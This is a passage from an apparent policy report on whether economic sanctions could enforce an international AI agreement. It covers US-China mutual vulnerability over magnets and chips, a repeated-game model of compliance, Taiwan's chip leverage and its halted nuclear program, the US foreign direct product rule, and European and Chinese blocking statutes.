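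Selective licensing may endanger a coalition enforcing an AI agreement more than a general embargo would. The European Union received record magnet supplies while the United States went short, so it would risk losing those supplies by joining American sanctions. If the coalition's members held firm, they could send some of their own metals and oxides to whichever country China had cut off, as the oil companies did with oil for Rotterdam in 1973. China meant its December 2024 order and October 2025 rule to prevent such sharing, but in December 2026 much of the order and all of the rule were suspended.

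## Whether mutual vulnerability prevents sanctions or enforces agreements

China can stop American factories by withholding magnets, and the United States can hold back Chinese AI by withholding chips. This is mutual vulnerability, in which each of two states can do the other serious economic harm. No court can compel either government to keep a promise, so fear of this harm may be the only thing that makes an AI agreement between them hold, even though the same fear would seem to stop either from enforcing it with sanctions.

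### One-sided dependence and network hubs

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that trade gives a state power over partners that depend on it. Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, turn this idea into a number. In simplified form, the power of state *n* over state *i* is

$$P_{n \to i} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{m^k_{in} - m^k_{ni}}{\varepsilon_k}$$

Here *m*ᵢₙ is the share of *i*'s imports in sector *k* that come from *n*, and *m*ₙᵢ is the share of *n*'s that come from *i*. Dividing by the trade elasticity, ε, gives more weight to goods that are hard to replace. Between 2001 and 2021, when this measure rose by one standard deviation, diplomatic contact between the two states rose by 38 percent the next year. The contacts range from negotiation offers to military threats, so the result does not show which state gave way.

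Because the measure is a difference, it is close to zero both for two states that barely trade and for two states that could do each other severe economic damage. It therefore captures one-sided dependence but not mutual vulnerability. The difference suggests which state has more bargaining power, while the size of each state's own exposure determines how much an economic conflict would harm it.

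Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponised interdependence* that payments, data and production tend to pass through a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can use it against others. This power does not come from trade between the two states. The state can read the information that passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, it could threaten even foreign companies that had no American offices, because they needed the American financial system. A state also needs suitable domestic institutions to use a hub in these ways. The United States, for example, could collect information from the internet but had no legal means to expel another country from it.

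A hub gives one-sided power over everyone who has no hub of their own. China and the United States control different hubs, so each can use this power against the other. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, points out that each weapon, taken alone, harms the target far more than the country using it. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024, and he cites an estimate that losing 30 percent of its neodymium would cost the United States more than $600 billion. That estimate is probably too high, since it exceeds the IMF paper's figure for losing 80 percent of all rare earths, but even the IMF figure is over 100 times China's export revenue. The United States has similar advantages in jet engines, advanced chips and the dollar. The two countries' mutual vulnerability therefore consists of several one-sided dependences in opposite directions.

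### The argument from nuclear deterrence

In the mid-1950s the United States threatened to answer even a conventional Soviet attack on Western Europe with nuclear weapons. According to a Hoover Institution account of nuclear deterrence, that changed once both sides had a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which made any nuclear exchange mutual suicide.

Applied to trade, the same argument has three premises: each side can inflict a loss the other would find unacceptable, neither can prevent the other from retaliating, and both know this. The conclusion is that neither side acts.

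In *Retaliation and Resilience*, Wright, Kratz and colleagues (2024) apply a term from nuclear strategy to China, which they credit with a considerable economic "second-strike capability". They examine how China would respond to sanctions, in a sequel to the Atlantic Council and Rhodium report on sanctions in a Taiwan crisis. If the United States alone restricted its exports, at least $79 billion of American goods and services would be at risk. If the whole G7 imposed heavy sanctions, the sanctions and China's response together would put about $358 billion of G7 exports and at least $460 billion of direct investment at risk. China could also restrict $477 billion of goods that the G7 depends on. These figures are the values of trade and assets, not of lost output. China is vulnerable too, because nearly 45 million Chinese jobs depend on demand from the G7.

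Because of those jobs, Wright and colleagues expect China not to answer every measure in kind. It would withhold goods it can stop selling with little harm to itself and that others cannot easily replace, such as rare earths, drug ingredients and graphite. China withheld rare earths a year later.

### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear war would destroy whole cities, and almost nothing a government wants is worth that. A full break with China would cost the United States around 2 percent of output, which a government might accept for a sufficiently important goal. A government can also choose economic measures that inflict or risk much less damage.

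Katharina Klotz argues in *Geo-economics and the new logic of MAD* (Engelsberg Ideas) that smaller harms can still deter if they are likely enough. She imagines a nuclear strike with a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year and a month-long closure of the Strait of Hormuz with a 10 percent chance. If the strike would do 100 times as much harm, the expected harm is equal. But economic attacks are more likely because they are cheap and easy to reverse, so states carry them out. Klotz accepts this and expects constant low-level economic conflict, a much weaker kind of peace than nuclear deterrence provides.

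The losses a state will accept also depend on politics. After Iran closed the strait in 2026, the Trump administration lifted sanctions on about 140 million barrels of Iranian oil to lower prices, even though it was at war with Iran. Fishman concludes that endurance matters more than the damage to GDP, and that America's main weakness is its low tolerance for pain. China may be better at enduring losses. RAND's *China's Economic Deterrence Playbook* lists preparing the population for economic shocks as part of China's strategy.

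Economic harm also falls first on private companies. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecom company ZTE off from American parts, and within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations. It survived because Xi personally asked Trump for a reprieve. In 2025 Ford temporarily closed a factory because it lacked magnets. Such losses can quickly get a head of government's attention, but a government can also compensate a few companies, which makes it easier to hold out.

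The second premise, that neither side can disable the other's ability to retaliate, is true only for a while. No sanction can destroy a Chinese refinery, but a buyer can reduce its dependence on Chinese refineries in advance by building stockpiles or funding other suppliers. Fishman suggests that the alternative supply need only be large enough to break the monopoly, provided that producers could expand it in a crisis. China is following a similar plan in finance, where about 1,700 institutions in more than 120 countries now participate in its payment system. Wright and colleagues expect China's ability to retaliate through trade to shrink as supply chains move, while its ability to get around financial sanctions grows.

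Governments appear to routinely reduce their exposure to countries with which their relations have worsened. Liu and Yang studied close elections that changed a country's foreign relations. When an election worsened relations with another state, that state bought less from the country in the following years and so became less exposed to it.

Mutual vulnerability is less stable than nuclear deterrence. Asia Society's *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium on Trade* warns that the balance will erode if either country removes its main weaknesses first. A government that expects to lose its leverage in five years has a reason to use it now.

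Governments also do not always know what their opponents can do. Fishman thinks American officials misjudged Iran, assuming that it would have to mine the strait and so block its own oil. Iran instead scared off other countries' tankers with a few drones and missiles while its own sailed through. Governments also have to judge whether an opponent is willing to act. Klotz believes the European Union, despite its size, deters almost nobody because nobody expects it to use its economic power.

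Mutual vulnerability did not prevent the United States and China from imposing severe restrictions in 2025, but it did stop the exchange from growing. According to the Hoover Institution account, two nuclear powers could still fight a conventional war if both were determined not to use nuclear weapons first. Similarly, two central states could exchange limited sanctions while both avoided a full break.

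### How the power to hurt can enforce a deal

The argument that mutual vulnerability deters sanctions assumes that the sanction is the first hostile act. If the target has already violated an agreement, the sanction is retaliation, and mutual vulnerability deters the violation instead. The effect depends largely on whether the target sees the sanction as an attack or as retaliation. If the agreement specifies what counts as a violation and what will follow, the target can expect the sanction and has less excuse to treat it as a new attack.

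The Busan truce works partly this way, because each government can restore its suspended restrictions if the other cheats. Domino Theory's *Why the Latest U.S.-China Trade Agreement Might Hold for Now* gives mutual deterrence as one reason to expect the truce to last. Another is that Trump and Xi planned to meet several more times, so each had future dealings to protect.

An AI agreement would be harder to enforce than one on trade restrictions, which are public and which a government can reverse. A government might hide a training run, and once it had the model, nobody could be sure it had deleted every copy.

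A threat to punish violations must come with an assurance that compliance will not be punished, because China has nothing to gain by complying if it expects the same restrictions either way. *The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) argues that neither government has built such assurances and that both are preparing for the next round. Wright and colleagues think a believable commitment to restraint can limit escalation as well as a threat can.

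The United States therefore faces an awkward choice over chips. Fishman explains that a state that wants to deter an adversary should let it become more dependent and hold the leverage in reserve, while a state that wants to weaken it should cut it off now. American chip controls mostly follow the second strategy. Selling China more chips would make a later cutoff more painful, but it would also give China more computing power it could use to break the agreement.

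### The repeated-game condition

The conditions given earlier for a believable threat covered a single dispute. Game theorists use a different condition for parties that expect to deal with each other again and again. Suppose a violation brings a one-time gain, *g*. From the next period on, the other party ends cooperation, and the violator loses *L* in every period. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period compared with the present one. Its losses are then worth

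$$dL + d^2L + d^3L + \dots = \frac{dL}{1-d}$$

and it complies if

$$g \le \frac{dL}{1-d}$$

Suppose a period is one year, *g* = 5 and *L* = 1. If *d* is 0.9, the limit is 9 and the party complies, but if *d* is 0.8, the limit falls to 4 and the party violates the agreement. The threshold is a *d* of about 0.83, so a small change in how much a government cares about the future can determine whether it complies. *d* is low for a leader who is impatient or who expects the relationship to end soon anyway.

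The basic condition assumes that the losses last forever and never shrink. The table below relaxes these assumptions, keeping *g* at 5 and *d* at 0.9.

| What happens after the violation | Value of the losses | Does the party comply? |
|---|---|---|
| It loses 1 every year, forever | 9.0 | Yes |
| The other party lifts the sanctions after five years | 3.7 | No |
| The other party lifts the sanctions after eight years | 5.1 | Yes |
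| The annual loss shrinks by a fifth each year as it finds substitutes | 3.2 | No |
| It already bore half of the restrictions before the violation | 4.5 | No |

The numbers are invented, but they show how hard the condition is to meet. Sanctions also hurt the sanctioning state, and few governments would accept eight years of losses when they could negotiate a way out. If the target expects the sanctioning state to give up sooner, it will discount the threat. The last row shows what a state loses by using its leverage early, since restrictions that a country already suffers cannot deter it from anything.

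### If one side expects a lasting advantage

The condition assumes that the violator would still fear punishment in later years. A government that expected AI to give it lasting dominance might think it would soon be too strong to punish. If it expected to reach that point after two years, it would count only two years of losses, which are worth 1.7 with the same numbers, far less than the gain of 5. The dominance itself would be a further gain.

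This would also change the other party's calculation, because it normally holds back from a full break to protect future trade and cooperation. If it believed its rival was about to dominate it, it would see little future cooperation to protect and might consider a ruinous sanction worthwhile.

Such an advantage is far from certain, however. Fishman suggests that if American companies keep their lead, businesses worldwide could come to depend on their models, giving the United States another chokepoint. That would be a great advantage, but it would presumably grow gradually as companies abroad adopted the models. In the meantime, American factories would still need Chinese magnets, unless better AI also helped to replace them.

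Uncertainty and delay make compliance more likely, but only up to a point. Suppose dominance would be worth 60 when it arrived and would end all later losses. If it would take two years, the violator complies only if it puts the chance of success below about 7 percent. If it would take ten years, the limit rises to about 17 percent. Trade losses are therefore unlikely to restrain a government that believes it has a real chance of dominance. *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) similarly finds that sanctions alone are unlikely to deter China over Taiwan, and recommends combining them with a diplomatic coalition and military preparations.

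### Which sanctions remain possible

Mutual vulnerability between China and the United States rules out ending all trade over a minor or doubtful violation. If China declared a data center a month late, an American threat to end all trade would not be credible, because doing so would hurt the United States much more than the late declaration had. Threats of lesser sanctions would also lack credibility if the other state would likely retaliate by restricting an input of which the sanctioning state has only a few weeks' supply.

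Mutual vulnerability leaves room for limited sanctions that the sanctioning state can lift when the violation stops, as long as that state can withstand retaliation of similar size. China would have good reason to limit its retaliation, given the jobs at stake. But Fishman warns that a target starts to adapt as soon as the first restriction takes effect, so gradually increasing pressure may never catch up. A government that chooses a limited sanction should therefore impose all of it at once.

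Despite mutual vulnerability, the sanctioning state could also break ties completely over a violation if it expected the violation to end in catastrophe or in its rival's dominance. However, a rival that expected to dominate might not give in.

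## Whether Taiwan's chip industry protects it from sanctions

Taiwan would be much weaker than China or the United States in an economic conflict. It imports nearly all of its fuel and relies on the United States to deter a Chinese attack. Its great advantage is that other countries cannot do without its chips, and many Taiwanese believe this protects them from invasion. The chips might not protect Taiwan from sanctions if it broke an AI agreement, for example by making chips for a banned project, because the United States is best placed to impose the sanctions and Taiwan depends on it for protection.

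### The silicon shield

The phrase "silicon shield" comes from the journalist Craig Addison. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000), he argued that American technology companies depended so heavily on Taiwanese hardware that the United States would very probably fight to defend the island. He compared Taiwan to Kuwait, which he thought an American-led coalition had rescued in 1991 mainly because of its oil.

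Later writers added a second argument, that China would hold back because it needs the chips too. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, dates this change to around 2021 and discusses a proposal that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. Taiwan might not have to destroy the machinery itself. TSMC's chairman said in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories "non-operable" (Taipei Times, 2022).

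It is hard to show that chips have kept the peace, although China would lose 11 percent of its GDP in the Bloomberg war scenario described earlier. China did not invade in the decades before Taiwan made anything irreplaceable, and a column in the Taipei Times (2025) points out that the United States opposed a Communist takeover long before the chips mattered. Bloomberg Economics gives a mainly military reason for China's restraint: American intervention could defeat an invasion, and defeat would be a catastrophe for the Communist Party.

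McKinney and Harris (2024) consider an invasion likely within ten years because almost everything that once deterred China has weakened. These deterrents weakened while the world was becoming more dependent on Taiwanese chips, so the chips are at best one deterrent among several. American export controls also make the chips a weaker deterrent. China cannot buy the best AI chips from TSMC without American permission, so it has less to lose by attacking, while its rivals would lose their main supply.

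Neither argument applies well to sanctions. If the United States imposes the sanctions, Taiwan has no other protector. Sanctions also need not destroy the factories. The sanctioning states can choose what to restrict, and they can lift the restrictions when Taiwan complies.

### Taiwan's share of advanced chips

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the most advanced chips range from 62 to 92 percent. The 92 percent figure is its share of factory capacity in 2019 for logic chips below 10 nanometers. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process in nanometers, and a lower number means a newer process. Bloomberg's 62 percent also measures capacity, but in 2024, when factories elsewhere had a larger share. *Fortifying Taiwan Against Geopolitical Shocks* (Simov 2025) gives 90 percent for 2024. Both 2024 figures could be right if the higher one covers only the newest processes or measures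 actual production rather than capacity.

The higher figures are the better guide for AI. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom design their AI chips for TSMC's processes, so spare capacity at Samsung would be little help to them in the first year of an embargo.

### TSMC's factories abroad

Factories outside Taiwan will reduce this dependence, but slowly. TSMC's first plant in Arizona has made 4-nanometer chips, which are good enough for leading AI processors, since late 2024. The second will start making 3-nanometer chips in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, according to *台积电法说会* (張, 2026). In July 2026 TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its American commitments to $265 billion. Fortune (2026) reports that the money will probably pay for four more plants, for chips of 2 nanometers and below.

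TSMC's first plant in Kumamoto, Japan, began mass production at the end of 2024. According to The Tribune, it makes 12- to 28-nanometer chips. These are too old for training large models. TSMC originally planned to make slightly newer chips at a second plant there, but Focus Taiwan reported in April 2026 that the second plant would make 3-nanometer chips from 2028. TSMC's plant in Dresden, Germany, was still under construction in early 2026 and will make specialty chips. It may protect European carmakers from a shortage, but it will not supply AI developers.

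The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips once the company finishes the plants it has announced. Even then, an embargo on Taiwan would cut off most of the rest. Over the next few years, TSMC plans 13 new plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan and only five or six abroad. Taiwan's government also intends to keep the most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

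The foreign plants, too, depend on TSMC's research and engineers in Taiwan, and in 2025 Nvidia's wafers from Arizona still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. The American government could seize the Arizona buildings in a dispute, but it would not gain the knowledge of the people who develop the next process.

### What Taiwan needs from others

Taiwan imports about 96 percent of its energy. Natural gas generates nearly half of its electricity, and its gas storage covers only about 11 days. To make leading-edge chips, TSMC needs lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML and American machines that deposit, etch and inspect chip layers. Its customers design their chips with American software, and about three-quarters of its revenue comes from North America. The United States also supplies nearly all of Taiwan's imported weapons.

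These dependences give the sanctioning states plenty to withhold, but not all of it would be wise to use.

| What the sanctioning states restrict | When it would hurt Taiwan | Effect on chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gas and oil | Within weeks | Production stops |
| Spare parts and service for chipmaking machines | Within months | Advanced production falls |
| New chipmaking machines | Over several years | Existing plants keep running but TSMC cannot expand |
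| Design software | As new designs fall due | Current chips continue, but new ones are delayed |
| Taiwanese exports other than chips | Within months | Almost none |
| American weapons | When China next threatens the island | None, unless China attacks |

The sanctions that would hurt Taiwan fastest would also cut off the supply of chips. A fuel embargo would have many of the same effects as a Chinese blockade, which Bloomberg estimates would cost the United States 3.2 percent of its GDP. An embargo would also need the cooperation of Australia and Qatar, which have been Taiwan's largest gas suppliers. Taiwan knows that no government would impose one over a minor violation.

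States that had agreed to limit AI might need Taiwan's chips slightly less, since they would be training fewer large models. But AI chips use a small share of leading-edge wafers, so most of the shortage from sanctions would fall on phones, computers and other products the agreement doesn't cover.

A ban on selling new chipmaking machines to TSMC is more promising. It would not disrupt current production, but it would threaten TSMC's future lead, which matters a great deal to Taiwan. However, American chip designers are counting on the expansion those machines would allow, and ASML would lose one of its best customers.

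Withholding weapons from Taiwan would not reduce the US chip supply at first, and Taiwan could hardly ignore the threat. But China might take the opportunity to attack, and the United States would then lose the chips and much of its credibility in Asia. An American president would therefore have good reasons not to carry out the threat over an AI violation. Taiwan could not be sure of that, however, since President Trump has openly questioned the logic of defending it.

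Mild sanctions may be enough, because Taiwan would gain so little from supplying a banned project. If the project spent $2 billion a year at TSMC, it would account for about 1 percent of the company's sales, which were $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. While chips are scarce, another customer would take the capacity if TSMC refused the order. The gain *G* in the condition *qD* ≥ *G* is then close to zero, so Taiwan would comply even if it thought the threat was probably a bluff (a low *q*) and the damage *D* would be modest.

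*G* would be much larger if Taiwan's government wanted the banned AI for itself, perhaps to defend the island against China. Taiwan once sought nuclear weapons for that reason.

### How the United States stopped Taiwan's nuclear program

China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, and within a few years Taiwan had a secret plan to build its own. It bought a research reactor from Canada, of the type that produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, and began work on reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel. Taiwan had meanwhile joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the plan violated.

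In 1976 American officials confronted Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, who promised that Taiwan would not reprocess fuel. The United States demanded more the next year, and Taiwan dismantled its reprocessing laboratory and gave up the plutonium it held. The United States had a lot to threaten Taiwan with, because it supplied the fuel for the nuclear power plants Taiwan was building, sold Taiwan weapons and, until 1980, was bound by treaty to defend it.

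In the 1980s Taiwan secretly began building another facility that could separate plutonium. The United States knew because Chang Hsien-yi, the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, was working for the CIA, which helped him flee to America in January 1988. Within weeks the United States had demanded that Taiwan shut the research reactor and abandon the new facility, and Taiwan did both. Nuclear plants produced about half of Taiwan's electricity in the mid-1980s, so losing American fuel would have been disastrous.

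This is strong evidence that a state with a vital protector gives in to that protector's threats, even on a matter of national survival. Taiwan was a friend with much more to lose than the United States, so its concessions also fit Drezner's theory. The United States won concessions twice without carrying out the worst of its threats. But the first success did not last, and the second depended on a spy. A government that hid a laboratory from inspectors might also hide an AI project, and it would have no need to give in until someone found the project.

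Doubts about American protection were also part of why Taiwan sought nuclear weapons. Its leaders wanted them more as the United States moved closer to China in the 1970s. A threat to abandon Taiwan over AI might frighten it into complying, but it might also convince Taiwan that it needs the forbidden technology.

The biggest difference from today is that the United States did not need Taiwan's chips then. TSMC opened only in 1987, a year before the nuclear program ended, and was far behind the leading edge. Cutting off Taiwan would have done the United States almost no harm, so Taiwan had good reason to believe the threats.

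### Pressure on Taiwan since 2025

The recent trade dispute is a better test of whether chips have changed this, because the United States pressed Taiwan with tariffs when its chips were already irreplaceable. By January 2026 the tariff on most Taiwanese goods was 20 percent. The United States agreed to lower it to 15 percent, and in return Taiwanese companies would invest at least $250 billion in American production and Taiwan would guarantee another $250 billion of credit. The US Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* also describes a partial exemption for Taiwanese chipmakers from future American chip tariffs. A company building a plant in the United States could import 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity duty-free, and the allowance would fall to 1.5 times once the plant was complete.

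In a second agreement in February, Taiwan promised to cut nearly all its tariff barriers. It also planned to buy $44.4 billion of American gas and oil by 2029, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The purchases will give the United States another supply it could withhold.

Later that month the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the legal basis for the American tariff, but the United States kept up the pressure under another law. Taiwan has paid a 10 percent tariff on its traditional industrial and farm goods since July. 張 reports in *美301調查出爐！對台稅率最高15% 貿易代表署列台灣｢不合理行為及政策｣* (2026) that the United States proposed a 15 percent rate on November 25, with exemptions that include semiconductors. According to 東森美洲電視's *快訊／美公布14國301調查！台灣獲最低「15%不疊加」* (2026), the United States could raise the rate to 25 percent if it was not satisfied with Taiwan's commitments. Taiwan's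 vice premier expects a final rate in early 2027. The separate chip tariffs had not appeared by late November.

The United States therefore won large promises from the world's most important chipmaker without interrupting the supply of chips. Drezner's theory predicts that the United States would not threaten a friend when the costs to both were nearly equal, but tariffs on machine tools and orchids cost Americans very little. The United States still made threats, but Taiwan's chips seem to have limited which ones.

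Some of the investment might have happened anyway. American officials credit the trade deal for TSMC's extra $100 billion, while TSMC cites demand from its American customers. Taiwan has also refused some demands. When the U.S. commerce secretary proposed in 2025 that American plants make half the chips the United States needs, Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun said Taiwan would not agree. Asia Times links the refusal to the belief that Taiwan's chips keep it safe. Taiwan would give up far less by obeying an order to stop supplying one banned project than by moving that much production abroad.

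### Taiwan's own export controls

Taiwan already restricts chip sales to some Chinese companies, largely in line with American policy. In June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to a list of organizations that Taiwanese companies may supply only with a government permit. The year before, researchers had taken apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020. The order had apparently come through another Chinese chip designer. A banned AI project could get chips the same way. In that case, better checks on TSMC's customers would do more good than sanctions on Taiwan, which would punish a government that had not known about the violation.

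In June 2026, sending AI chips to China without authorization was still not a crime in Taiwan, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026). Taiwan's leaders were uneasy about restricting an industry that had given it the world's fifth-largest stock market, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026). But the February agreement had committed Taiwan to new rules against such shipments. By October the government was preparing to control exports of AI servers and the latest chips, with up to five years in prison for smugglers. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* reports that the economy minister explained that Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" to the United States. Chuang (2026) adds in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that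 Taiwan plans to align its rules with the American rule covering foreign goods made with American technology.

Taiwan has been cautious about using its chip exports to put pressure on other countries. In September 2025 it announced that exports of chips and other goods to South Africa would need approval, because South Africa had downgraded Taiwan's representative office and wanted it out of the capital. Two days later, before the rule took effect, Taiwan suspended it and said that South Africa had asked for talks. South Africa had pointed out that it supplies platinum-group metals that chipmakers need. Given this caution toward South Africa, Taiwan is unlikely to answer American sanctions by withholding chips from the United States, which supplies it with weapons.

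This assumes that the United States wants the agreement enforced. If the banned project were Chinese, the United States almost certainly would, and Taiwan would have little reason to resist. If the project were American, Europe or Japan might threaten Taiwan for supplying it. Taiwan would then have to choose between some of its customers and the United States, which protects it, and would probably keep making the chips.

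## Whether other states can resist or penalize the United States

A government that objected to American conduct over AI could resist by telling its companies to ignore American restrictions, or it could penalize the United States with sanctions of its own. Resistance has mostly failed since 2018, because companies fear losing access to the American market and the dollar more than they fear their own governments. Penalties have worked better, but mainly in disputes over tariffs and subsidies, which matter far less to Washington than a leading AI program would.

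### What each side could withhold

Sanctions on the United States could restrict what it buys or what it sells. China has already restricted mineral exports to the United States. Taiwan and South Korea could withhold chips and memory, but both depend on the United States for defense. Europe could more realistically close its market to American companies. The European Union bought about €480 billion of American services in 2024, although that includes fees Irish subsidiaries paid to their American parents.

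The EU could also freeze the assets of American officials or companies, but this would take a unanimous vote of the 27 member governments (von Daniels, 2026, *Positioning the Anti-Coercion Instrument in the Greenland Crisis*). Von Daniels thinks sanctions on a few individuals would be mostly symbolic, while sanctions on major companies would probably provoke retaliation that hurt Europe more than the United States.

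The United States would have plenty of counter-sanctions to choose from.

| What the United States could withhold | When it would hurt | What might hold Washington back |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | As buyers try to expand | Nvidia and other designers lose sales |
| Chip design software | As new designs fall due | Foreign chipmakers that supply American companies suffer too |
| Cloud services | Within hours | Customers who leave may never return |
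| Frontier models | Within hours | Users can switch to Chinese models |
| Dollar payments | Within days | Other states look harder for alternatives to the dollar |
| Military protection | When an enemy attacks or threatens to | The United States loses bases and allies |

Washington has little experience of using cloud services this way against allies. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States sanctioned him, though Microsoft says it never cut off the court itself. In November 2026 the Commerce Department abolished the separate export classification for frontier model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). But the leading American models mostly run on servers that a few American companies control,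 so Washington would need to order only those companies to cut off access.

### How American law follows a foreign chip

The United States can also restrict chips that no American company made or sold. Its foreign direct product rule is an extraterritorial control over goods made abroad with American technology. The rule dates from 1959, and for 60 years it covered little besides military goods and satellites. *Out of Control*, a comment in the Chicago Journal of International Law, breaks it down into three tests:

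1. **Inputs.** Did the maker use listed American technology or software to produce the item? If not, did the factory use essential equipment that was itself a product of such technology? Testing equipment counts as essential.
2. **Product.** Is the item on a list of sensitive goods? For AI chips, this depends mainly on their performance.
3. **Destination.** Is the item going to a country or a company that the rule covers?

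Suppose TSMC makes an AI chip in Taiwan for a data center in Germany. TSMC's factory uses American machines, so the chip meets the first test even if it contains no American parts. It meets the second because it is powerful. An older version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* limited the third test for such chips to those bound for China or Macau, or based on Chinese designs. The test now covers the whole world, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule left this unchanged.

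The chip bound for Germany is therefore already under American jurisdiction, but TSMC needs a license to ship it only if the United States requires one for that destination. In November the United States added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the destinations that require a license, with an exception for American-owned buyers. It could add Germany in the same way, without a new law or Taiwan's consent.

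For some blacklisted companies, the United States dropped the product test in 2020. *Out of Control* illustrates the result with Seagate, an Irish-registered maker of hard drives. Seagate legally shipped machines to its factory in Singapore and used them to coat the disks in ordinary drives, which normally needed no license. But the machines were products of listed American technology, so selling the drives to Huawei, a blacklisted Chinese company, broke American law. Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty in 2023.

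The November rule also covers computing power that a customer rents from abroad. A data center anywhere needs a license for advanced chips if it provides more computing than the equivalent of roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Existing operators above that limit have 90 days to get a license or face possible export restrictions. A similar rule against a European country would close the main way around a chip embargo.

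This power lasts only as long as foreign factories need American machines, and each use gives the factories' owners a reason to look for alternatives. *Out of Control* also argues that the version without a product test probably violates international law, or soon will, because it restricts goods that pose no danger. But foreign governments have no effective court where they can challenge it.

### The Soviet gas pipeline, 1982

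European governments defeated an early American attempt to control products made abroad. After Poland's Communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan stopped American companies from selling equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to European companies that built turbines and compressors under American licenses.

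Britain, France, West Germany and Italy objected. The British government used a 1980 law to forbid companies to comply, and France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. When companies shipped equipment, Washington barred them from buying some or all American goods and technology, but it could not stop the deliveries. Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. He publicly presented this as part of an agreement with the allies to study their trade with the Soviet bloc, but France denied agreeing to anything. Gas from the pipeline reached France in 1984.

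Several circumstances helped the Europeans. They had signed the contracts before the ban, needed the jobs during a recession, and already had some of the American parts for the turbines. The United States was also still selling grain to the Soviet Union, which made its demand look unfair. And the penalties cut companies off from American goods but still let them use American banks.

### The blocking statute and INSTEX

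In 1996 the United States passed laws against foreign companies that used property confiscated by Cuba or invested in Iranian or Libyan oil and gas. The EU responded with a blocking statute, a law that forbids companies to obey another state's sanctions. The statute also let European companies recover damages from anyone who won an American lawsuit against them. The EU also complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which settles trade disputes.

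The dispute ended well for Europe. President Clinton and his successors kept suspending the right to sue over Cuban property, and in 1998 the United States waived sanctions on the French oil company Total for a gas investment in Iran. The EU let its WTO complaint lapse. But this was a bargain between governments, and it did not show that companies would defy Washington if the bargain broke down.

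The EU's blocking statute did not stop large European companies from giving up business in Iran when the United States renewed its sanctions in 2018. President Trump withdrew that May from the nuclear deal, under which Iran had accepted limits on its program in return for relief from sanctions. The EU wanted to keep the deal alive, so in August it extended the statute to the renewed sanctions. Total left its latest Iranian gas project that month, and Siemens, Maersk and other large companies also gave up business there. Trade between the EU and Iran fell from about €21 billion in 2017 to about €5 billion in 2019.

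The companies had compared the penalties for defying the United States with those for defying the EU. Total said that American banks took part in more than 90 percent of its financing. The French bank BNP Paribas had paid the United States nearly $9 billion in 2014 for handling payments that American sanctions forbade. A German company that violated the EU's blocking statute risked a fine of no more than €500,000, and it could avoid even that by saying it had left Iran for commercial reasons. In 2021 the EU's highest court made this defense somewhat harder by requiring a company to prove its reasons if the evidence suggests that it was obeying American sanctions. But the court also held that judges should consider how much the company would have lost by disobeying.

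France, Germany and Britain tried to solve the payment problem with INSTEX, a company they founded in January 2019 to settle trade with Iran without sending money across Iran's border. For example, if a German company sold medicine to an Iranian hospital and an Iranian company sold pistachios to a French shop, the shop would pay the German company and the hospital would pay the Iranian one. This works only if trade is roughly balanced. INSTEX did not handle oil, Iran's main export, so there were few Iranian sales to offset against European ones.

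The payment channel INSTEX completed a single transaction, a sale of medical goods worth about €500,000 in March 2020, and its owners closed it in 2023. Even a better channel would have done little for Total or Siemens, because being able to move the money would not have protected their American business from punishment.

### China's orders to disobey

China has much more power over companies on its territory than the EU does, and in 2026 it began to use its own blocking rules. According to Geopolitechs' *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions* (2026), the United States sanctioned Hengli Petrochemical, a refiner in Dalian, on April 24. On May 2 China's commerce ministry issued its first order under rules adopted in 2021. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) explains that the order forbids anyone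 in China, including the Chinese subsidiaries of foreign companies, to comply with American sanctions on five refineries accused of trading with Iran. The ministry can fine violators, and a refinery can sue a company that refuses to deal with it.

A company can still ask the ministry for an exemption from the order. China could grant one to a large bank that would otherwise have to choose between breaking Chinese law and losing its access to dollars.

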